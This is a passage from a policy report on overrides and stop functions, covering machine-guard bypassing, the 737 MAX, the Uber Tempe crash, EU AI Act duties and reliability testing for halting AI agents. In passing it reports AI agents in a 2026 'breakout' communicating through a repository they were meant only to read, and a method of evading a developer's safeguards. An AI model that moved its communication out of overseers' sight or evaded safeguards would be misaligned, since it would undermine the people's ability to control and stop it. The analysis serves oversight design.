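The model leaves out most of the harm to the injured worker. In Germany, the accident insurer normally compensates the worker, and the employer is largely protected from lawsuits, although the insurer can recover its costs from an employer that was grossly negligent. A firm can therefore profit from a bypass even when the total harm is greater than the gain.

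The model also assumes that somebody makes the calculation. Many bypasses begin with an operator who thinks the machine is safe. On a six-point scale, operators in the German study rated the danger from a bypass at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Operators who have worked without a guard for years and never been hurt will tend to see little risk, and a larger fine for their employer does not change how they see it.

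Personal penalties may influence managers more than a fine the company can pay. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine whose light barrier someone had dismantled. The case reached court only after the death, and the court imposed a custodial sentence and a fine on the management for tolerating the bypass.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

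Commercial pressure can also weaken an override during design. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. It wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money and takes pilots off their schedules. According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary.

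The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Minutes of a 2013 meeting, which the committee obtained, record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training.

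Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The software acted only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser much further and dropped the g-force condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could now make it push the nose down repeatedly.

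The change also made the pilots' override more important, and Boeing had weakened it. On earlier 737s, pilots could interrupt automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS because pilots would be pulling back in the manoeuvres MCAS was designed for. They could still counter MCAS with switches under their thumbs, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it completely, they had to recognise the problem and use two cutout switches. On the previous model, one of these switches disabled the automatic system but left the thumb switches working, whereas on the MAX either one disabled the thumb switches as well.

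Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, so pilots knew nothing about it. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. Most of the aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, because Boeing's supplier had mistakenly linked the alert to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

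On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. Boeing then issued instructions to use the cutout switches. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight did so in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the electric system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

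Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

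The documents establish that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, but not that anyone there weighed the savings against the risk of a crash and accepted that risk. In the model's terms, Boeing knew the gain, because a contract stated part of it, but greatly underestimated the harm to itself, which eventually came to more than $20 billion. Before the MAX could fly again, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors, acted only once per event, and left pilots able to overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training.

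### Competition between AI developers

An extra month of safety testing may matter little to a company developing advanced AI models if its competitors also wait, but the company can lose its lead if they don't. Some developers have therefore published safety frameworks that let them relax their commitments when a competitor moves ahead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

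Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. If a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. The company would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. As described earlier, the policy's July 2026 version commits the company to delay in only two of three competitive scenarios. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

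There is a serious argument for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, one company's restraint may prevent little harm while giving customers and influence to a less careful rival. A commitment without such a clause could also become so expensive that the company abandons it. With the clause, the public can at least know in advance when the company might loosen its safeguards.

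But the argument depends on the second release adding little risk, which will not always be true. A rival's model may be expensive, closely monitored or weaker at the dangerous task, and a second unprotected model gives attackers an alternative if the first company secures its own. The clauses can also trigger one another. If one company drops a test because a rival has launched, the rival can cite that decision to justify dropping one of its own tests. Each company judges for itself whether its conditions apply, and does so when it has the most to lose from delay. Machinery law does not let a factory remove its guards because a competitor has done so.

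Several events in 2026 show that AI companies sometimes accept safety limits despite competition. According to Perez, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions in June. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic thus limited what it could sell to most of its customers. OpenAI's partial pause in its work on Astra, described earlier, is another example.

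The government played a larger part in other delays that summer. After the export-control order of 12 June, Anthropic did not restore full access to its models until 1 July. By then it had trained another classifier to block the method of evading its safeguards that had prompted the order. OpenAI protested but delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although its agreement with the government was voluntary. These delays lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would let a rival stay ahead for a year.

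Many people in the industry seem to doubt that companies can slow down alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control how fast AI research is automated. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. If every company has to wait at the same checkpoint, none can gain a lead by skipping it. But the endorsements do not oblige any company to wait, and Perez adds that these proposals concern the pace of development and do not settle who may stop a system already in use.

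### Legitimate reasons for disabling a safeguard

Some work is impossible with the safeguard on. A technician setting up a milling machine may need to watch the tool cut, but the machine stops whenever the door opens. In the German study, around 30 to 40 percent of the machines whose safeguards workers had bypassed for setting-up or automatic operation offered no safe way to do that work without a bypass. Under the DGUV's 2021 guidance, a missing set-up mode is a design fault that the manufacturer is responsible for.

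The remedy is often a special operating mode that replaces one form of protection with another. For example, the machine might run with the door open, but only slowly and while the worker holds down a switch. At Meissner, a German toolmaker, workers bypassed guards mainly on milling machines without such modes. Workers with access to the modes had to use the lowest possible speeds. A substantial modification to an existing machine can make its owner legally responsible as the manufacturer, but DGUV adds that installing such a mode does not usually count as one if it reduces the risk.

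A safeguard that keeps stopping a process by mistake can be dangerous. In a chemical plant, for example, every false shutdown requires a hazardous restart. An operator who temporarily disables a faulty sensor while another one protects the process may be making the plant safer. The operator still needs to repair the sensor, because the plant has no backup until then.

Two automatic braking systems in the same car may also issue contradictory commands if they interpret an object differently. Partly to prevent such conflicts, Uber switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, including in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Preventing conflicts was a sound reason, but it justified disabling Volvo's system only if Uber's provided equivalent protection.

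Aircraft designers have dealt with a similar conflict without disabling either system. An airliner's traffic system may command a descent to avoid another aircraft, while its ground warning system may command a climb. When both detect a danger, the ground warning takes priority, and near the ground the traffic system stops issuing commands to descend. This works because the designers know about both systems in advance. A company that adds its own software to another manufacturer's vehicle may need that manufacturer's help to set similar priorities.

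A good reason to bypass a safeguard also applies only during the task. In the German study, workers who had disabled a safeguard for a particular task, such as setting up a machine, left it disabled during automatic production in 69 percent of cases.

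## How responsibility for an override gets lost between firms

Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking during road tests left two companies, two governments and one employee each responsible for part of a test car's safety. When the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, only the employee faced criminal charges. Even more firms share control of an AI agent, and EU law can require a firm to provide a way to stop the agent even if the firm has little power to do so.

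### The Tempe crash

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed a crash largely from the car's own records. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m., the car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

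| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman about 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicted no collision |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looked up from the centre console |
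| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman early enough but failed to predict where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

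Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard, and the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Even after the delay, it would not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision entirely, not if it would merely make one less severe.

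By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit the woman at about 17 mph if it had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency. In practice it would have hit her at a higher speed than that, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber also limited how abruptly the software could apply them.

Volvo's own system could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo had enabled Uber to set the car up this way. The two systems could have issued conflicting brake commands, and the companies said that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The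 simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the same model also avoided the collision or slowed substantially when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested it on a track with a dummy.

Uber and Volvo had resolved the conflict by the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies had worked out which system's braking command would take priority. Volvo's braking now stayed on while Uber's software drove.

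#### The findings and the prosecution

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in the year before the crash, so it had reason to know that they did not always watch the road.

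Neither government had required much of Uber. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because no standard required cars to have it. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and judge whether the safeguards in them were adequate.

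Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars if they kept an operator in the car. The NTSB counted the state's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported 20 months later, other companies could still test there just as Uber had.

In March 2019 prosecutors said they would not charge Uber, which had settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

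### Blame and the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system, according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry.

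Elish draws her examples from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. In the history of the autopilot, she found that people kept focusing on the pilot's responsibility even as automation took over more of the pilot's work.

Much of the Tempe case fits her argument. The operator did not design the one-second delay, decide that it should begin without an alert, switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, or choose to work alone. Each of these decisions made the car depend more on her attention, and nobody who made them faced charges. Uber also relied on her to stay alert during monotonous work, which people find hard to do, and she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

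But operators have duties, and this one had more control than Elish's term suggests, because she could have taken over at any time by touching the brake. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks to do this and had banned phones at the wheel, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching videos. Putting on a television show is also different from gradually losing concentration. If operators faced no consequences for this, they would have less reason to watch the road, and a human backup would offer less protection.

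Holding the operator responsible was therefore reasonable but not enough, because convicting her could not change how the software braked. Uber did change it, and in the company's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

Criminal law is also poorly suited to a design that many employees at two companies helped produce, because it may be hard to prove that any one of them committed an offence. A rule could have made one person responsible earlier by requiring a named manager to justify switching off Volvo's automatic braking, much as a broker's chief executive must certify the firm's trading controls.

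### Six places to halt an AI agent

Uber's operator could at least stop the whole car with one pedal. Nobody can stop an agentic system so simply, because a model produces text and a separate program, often running on a different firm's servers, turns that text into actions such as sending an email or changing a record. Perez identifies six places where somebody can halt such a system, but none of them stops every part.

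| Where to halt the system | Who usually controls it | What may continue or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| The program's connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may try again, use another tool or find another route |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud operator | Somebody can restart the program on another server |
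| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with some requests to tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use keep working, because export controls cover only who can acquire them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the site remain, and the logs may be damaged |

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent starts ordering parts that nobody needs. The model has told the program to place forty orders, and the program has placed ten. If the model provider stops the model, the program may still place the other thirty. Shutting down the program's server prevents that, unless somebody restarts the program elsewhere. Neither step cancels the ten orders already placed, so somebody has to contact the suppliers. Perez stresses that no halt at any of the six places reverses what an agent has already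 done outside its own system.

This list of ways to intervene is not complete. In the July 2026 breakout, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software repository that they were supposed to read but not change. Blocking that channel would have been another way to intervene, but a hard one to plan for because nobody had intended the repository to be used for communication.

Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, processors or power supply on which a deployment runs, and none that provides for halting a system in several places at once. The firms involved would have to coordinate a halt themselves, and such coordination can be fragile. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in 2008. One participant later said that the group couldn't force its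 members to do anything, because they would quit.

### How Article 25 moves the provider's duties

The EU AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for building in a stop function, and Article 25 can change who the provider is. As Perez explains, a firm takes over the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
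- It changes what a system is for, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original firm then no longer counts as the provider of that system, even if it still runs the model behind it. It keeps any duties it has as the provider of a general-purpose model.

Suppose a technology company sells an AI office assistant that runs on the company's servers. A hospital sets up the assistant to rank emergency patients by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The hospital then becomes the provider and must make sure its staff can stop the assistant safely, even though the technology company runs both the program and the model.

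The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and give it the necessary information and "reasonably expected technical access". But the Act ties this help to meeting the Act's requirements, particularly the conformity assessment, and does not mention helping in an emergency. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

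A good argument for this arrangement is that a company that sells an office assistant should not have to answer for a medical use it ruled out. The rule may also discourage hospitals from repurposing products they cannot control. But if the hospital goes ahead anyway, it has the legal duty and the least ability to carry it out. When a firm only puts its name on another firm's high-risk system, the two can avoid this problem by agreeing that the original provider keeps the duties.

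#### What supplier contracts must cover

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its tools, services and components. It must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Because compliance includes the stop function, a provider can argue that its suppliers must give it the access it needs to build that function.

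However, Perez points out that Article 25 does not say what these firms owe each other when somebody has to stop the system. An agreement could meet the legal requirement without settling any of these points:

- who halts which part, and in what order
- how quickly a supplier must respond, including at night
- who confirms that every part has stopped
- which records the firms must preserve
- who may restart the system

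A small software firm can ask for such terms, but it may have little chance of getting them from a large model provider that offers every customer the same contract. The firm's customers are not normally parties to that contract, so a hospital that uses the software may not know what the firm can demand from the model provider.

### Who should have the duty to stop

The law could place the duty to stop an agentic system on the provider, on the deployer, or on whoever controls each part of it. An invented example shows how each rule would work.

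A hospital uses an agent that ranks emergency patients, orders blood tests and assigns beds. A software firm sells the agent under its own name and runs it on rented servers. The agent uses a model that runs on a model provider's servers. Under the AI Act, the software firm is the agent's provider and the hospital is its deployer. One night, after the model provider updates the model, a nurse notices that the agent has begun ranking patients with chest pain too low.

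In the safe state here, staff rank the patients themselves. They have to take over before anyone disconnects the agent, or at the same moment. Otherwise the screens may keep showing an old ranking as if it were current, and new patients may not appear on it. Staff must also recheck patients the agent has already ranked. The table shows which of the necessary steps the firm with the duty could carry out itself under each rule.

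| Step | Who can do it | Duty on the provider | Duty on the deployer | Duty on each controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the wrong rankings | Hospital | No | Yes | Not covered |
| Cut off the agent's access to hospital systems | Hospital | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shut down the program for all customers | Software firm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stop the model or restore its earlier version | Model provider | No | No | Yes |
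| Recheck patients and correct orders | Hospital | No | Yes | Not covered |

#### The provider

A duty on the provider gives regulators one firm to hold responsible. The software firm knows how the program works, can build in a stop once for all its customers, and can protect other hospitals that use the same product. It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the other two.

But the software firm cannot see the patients and may not learn of the problem until the hospital calls. It also cannot restore the earlier version of the model without the model provider's help. Under Article 25, the duty could also move. If the hospital had substantially modified the agent, it would have become the provider, even though the software firm still ran the program.

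#### The deployer

The hospital is likely to notice the harm first and can respond within minutes by cutting off the agent's access and ranking patients by hand. The AI Act's duty to suspend use relies on this advantage. But the hospital can stop only its own use, so other hospitals may keep using the faulty rankings.

The hospital can also do little to find out what went wrong. Perez compares deployers of AI with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but employ maintenance engineers and monitor flight data. An airline can therefore challenge a manufacturer's account of a fault, while a hospital largely has to accept what its suppliers tell it.

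If the hospital alone had a duty to stop the agent, it could end up in the same position as Uber's operator. It would be closest to the harm and the easiest to blame, though it had no control over the update that caused the problem. The blame might then pass to the nurse on duty.

#### Whoever controls each part

Perez proposes requiring each party that can halt an agent to maintain that ability and use it when ordered. In the example, the model provider would have to be able to stop serving the agent, the software firm to shut down the program, and the hospital to cut off access. Each duty would stay with the firm that has practical control, whatever name is on the product.

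Even under this rule, every firm could do its part correctly and still leave patients in danger. If the hospital cuts off the agent's access, the software firm might mistake this for a technical fault and restore the connection. The rule also makes no one responsible for noticing the wrong rankings or correcting the agent's orders. Perez would address the coordination problem by requiring, before deployment, a plan that binds every party needed to stop the agent.

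A duty on every controller could also be excessive. A cloud operator with thousands of customers may not know which of its servers runs a hospital's agent, and cutting the power to a data centre could disable other hospitals' systems. For the triage agent, such measures would add cost and danger but little protection. They make more sense for an agent that could copy itself to other servers, or for an operator that refuses to stop.

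The best arrangement gives each firm a duty for the parts it controls and makes one firm responsible for coordination. The software firm is the natural coordinator because it deals with both the hospital and the model provider. It would write the plan with them, call the model provider in an emergency, and confirm to the hospital that every part had stopped. The hospital would have to watch for errors, suspend its own use without waiting for anyone's agreement, and correct what the agent had already done. The model provider would have to answer the software firm's call at any hour.

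The same arrangement would have made more people responsible for the car in Tempe, though the operator would still have had to watch the road. Uber, as coordinator, would have had to keep Volvo's braking on or provide an equally good substitute before it tested on public roads. Volvo, which helped make it possible to switch the braking off, would have had to help solve the conflict between the two systems before the crash instead of after it.

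## Turning the duty into a requirement that can be tested

Giving each firm a duty for the parts it controls achieves little if nobody can tell whether the firm has met it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't specify how quickly or reliably the procedure must work.

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks emergency patients, and both products take four minutes to hand the ranking back to staff. A French inspector could accept one product while a German inspector rejected the other, and nothing in the Act would show which of them was right. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards virtually any implementation could count as compliant, because a firm can always argue afterwards that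 it chose the best available option. They sketch a checklist based on Article 14 that includes whether there is a stop button, but an auditor could tick that item even if the button took ten minutes to work.

Vague rules also hurt careful firms. A small business without a compliance department may give up on a useful system because it cannot tell whether the system would comply.

CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write most European technical standards, want requirements to be "objectively verifiable". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) give a medical example in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's specification for tests that diagnose HIV or the Covid-19 virus sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should use the test, what to record and which thresholds the test must exceed. Two laboratories that follow the specification should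 therefore reach the same verdict on a test.

### Six properties to test

Regulators could test the same properties in every industry but let each industry set its own pass marks, since an escalator can stop in seconds and a chemical plant may need hours. The table applies six properties to the hospital triage agent from the previous section, with invented pass marks.

| Property | What the tester checks | Pass mark for the triage agent |
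|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | The time from the command to the system's last action | No new rankings or orders after 10 seconds |
| Safe state | Whether the system reaches an end condition written down in advance | Screens mark the old ranking as invalid, and staff have a full list of patients |
| Independence | Whether the stop works when the AI itself malfunctions | The stop works while the agent is frozen, overloaded or reporting false information |
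| Genuine command | Whether the right people can stop the system and others cannot | Any nurse on duty can stop it, but text in a patient's file cannot |
| Test interval | How often the operator tests the whole chain | Every three months and after every update |
| Restart | Who may restart the system, and after what checks | A named doctor, once staff have found the cause |

Process plants offer a model for keeping an override independent of the system it stops. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of slides for engineering students by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a storage tank with a control system that regulates how fast it fills. If the control system wrongly opens its valve, the tank can overflow. A separate safety system therefore has its own level sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve, so a fault in the control system does not disable the protection. An override that relies on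 an AI agent to read and obey a "stop" message lacks this separation. A program that withdraws the agent's access to hospital systems provides it, as long as the agent cannot change the program.

A second stop helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three sensors, at least two of which must work. If 10 percent of dangerous failures disable all three sensors at once, these shared failures account for about 87 percent of the chance that the group fails. Likewise, two stop buttons that send their commands over the same network are little better than one.

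Checking that a stop command is genuine can delay it. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, but a stop that works over the internet needs protection from outsiders, and if that protection is a password, a nurse who has forgotten it cannot use the stop. A tester should therefore try to trigger the stop without permission and time how long an authorised person takes to trigger it.

### How process plants measure reliability

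The time to stop matters only if the stop works at all. Engineers at process plants measure this reliability by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function does not work when needed. A plant's safety function fails if its sensor, logic unit or shutdown valve fails, so engineers add the three probabilities.

Some dangerous failures reveal themselves, for example when a sensor loses power and triggers a fault signal. Others stay hidden until somebody tests the function or an emergency occurs. A stuck valve looks exactly like a working one as long as nobody tries to close it. For a single channel, the average probability of failure on demand from hidden failures is roughly

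λ × τ / 2

where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures per hour and τ is the number of hours between tests. The chance that the channel fails at some point between two tests is about λ × τ. On average the failure happens halfway through the interval, so the channel is out of action for half of it, which explains the division by two. The formula assumes that failures are rare and equally likely at any time, and that each test finds every hidden failure and restores the channel to full working order.

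If the function has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failing in an emergency is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. It would fail in about one emergency out of 230.

Engineers sort such results into the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems.

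| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 emergencies |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

A result of 0.0044 is in the range for level 2, but to reach that level the system must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and check it. For functions that have to act often, the levels use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, according to lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university.

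The failure rate in the example is realistic. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists 0.5 undetected dangerous failures per million hours for a pressure sensor, 2.1 for a valve assembly and about 0.02 for the logic units together. With yearly tests, the formula gives about 0.011 for the whole chain, which is only level 1. Testing every six months halves that, which raises the chain to level 2. About 80 percent of the risk comes from the valve assembly, so a better logic unit would make almost no difference.

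#### What bypassing does to the number

Now suppose that staff bypass the function in the first example for 2 percent of the year, or about a week, while the plant keeps running. During that week the function cannot work at all. The rest of the time it fails with a probability of 0.0044:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.024

The function has dropped from level 2 to level 1. Buying better equipment cannot restore level 2, because even a flawless device would have a probability of failure of 0.02 if staff switched it off 2 percent of the time. Once a safety function is reasonably well built, the time it spends bypassed can matter more than its design quality.

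Lundteigen and Rausand count known downtime in this way only if the process continues during the repair, because there is nothing to protect against when the plant is stopped. In one of their cases, either of two devices can stop the process, and the probability that neither works because of hidden failures is 0.000026. If staff switch off both devices for a month whenever one needs repair, they add about 0.0015 to that probability, more than fifty times the original figure.

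The more reliable a safety function is, the less time it can be bypassed. The poster *Using Time At Risk to set time limit for bypassing an IPL* (2022) sets time limits for bypassing any independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard that works without relying on others. It allows bypassing to raise the probability of failure to three times its nominal value. A function with a nominal probability of 0.1 may then be bypassed for 73 days a year, one with 0.01 for 7.3 days, and one with 0.001 for about 17.5 hours. These limits assume that the function is needed no more than about once a year.

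Ordinary maintenance can use up such an allowance. Deshpande, in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, describes a Total refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where operators bypassed safety functions for tests, start-ups and faulty instruments. A bypass could last 60 hours before it needed further approval. One 60-hour bypass a year would raise the 0.0044 in the example to about 0.011, just outside level 2. This figure probably overstates the danger, because the refinery also required extra precautions during a bypass, such as constant monitoring of a tank's level.

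Some bypassing is unavoidable, but a week a year per instrument is far more than repairs should require. The engineering consultancy Kenexis considers a plant with 100 safety instruments, each of which fails once every 20 years and takes 72 hours to repair. Those repairs would require 360 hours of bypassing a year across the plant, or an average of 3.6 hours per instrument. A bypass time of 175 hours a year for one instrument is almost fifty times that average.

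The usual calculations can also overstate how safe a plant is. *SIL 3 SIL 2 and Unicorns* (2019) criticises the standards for leaving human error during maintenance and operation out of the calculation that verifies a safety integrity level. If a technician forgets to switch a safety function back on after a test, it may stay off for months while its paperwork still shows level 3.

### What existing standards supply for AI

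Standards for AI cover several of the six properties but do not yet provide a test. The most relevant international document is ISO/IEC TS 8200. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes it as a "basic framework" that covers how people can observe a system's state, how the system moves between states, and how control passes between the system and a person. This gives engineers common terms for time to stop and safe state, but someone must still decide how many seconds a system may take to stop.

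Other work concerns AI inside the safety function itself, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and halts a robot. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the 2010 software part of IEC 61508 recommends against AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot verify an AI system's functions piece by piece. ISO and IEC are preparing the TS 22440 series to set requirements for such uses, as well as ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight. Both were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body. DIN lists the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 42105 as *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, which was open for comment until February 2026.

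#### The European standards

The European standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act carry the most legal weight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Firms do not have to follow them, but authorities presume that a system which conforms to one meets the legal requirements it covers. A precise standard on human oversight would thus give inspectors in every member state the same criteria, while a vague one would extend that presumption to firms whose stop functions nobody had properly tested.

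The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, but CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties. By the time of the update, only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, had appeared. It covers how providers organise their quality management and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An inspector therefore cannot use it to decide whether a particular stop is fast enough.

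The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Its public consultation ends on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute. The standard is "not specific to any particular sector", so it could serve as a common test. DIN's table of contents includes sections on the time available to react, on testing for automation bias, and on functions for moving the system to a safe state and for disregarding, overriding and reversing its output. No section heading mentions independence from the AI, the interval between tests or the conditions for restarting. Security against false commands may fall under a separate draft on cybersecurity.

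CEN and CENELEC have tried to catch up by shortening their procedure. They can now skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation goes well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next edition. If they use this procedure for the human oversight standard, a weak definition of the safe state could remain in the first edition even if a commenter had pointed it out. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

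The duties for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure start in December 2027, and firms need time to redesign their products, so there is a good case for setting the standards quickly. But setting a pass mark for a stop function is partly a political choice about how much risk the public should bear. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to make the development of these standards more open.

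A pass mark will be hardest to set for harm to people's rights. The AI Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it gives no numerical threshold for harms such as bias, as Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the standard-setters feel they lack the expertise and authority to set one. A tester can time how quickly a benefits system stops after a caseworker presses the stop button, but without a threshold cannot say how many wrongly rejected claims should have made the caseworker press it.

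### Do failure rates suit software and people?

An engineer might object that borrowing numbers from process plants gives a false impression of precision. Valves fail in similar ways, and plants have records of thousands of them, which they need because a single device reveals very little. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two undetected failures per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. Stop functions for AI systems are too new to have comparable records.

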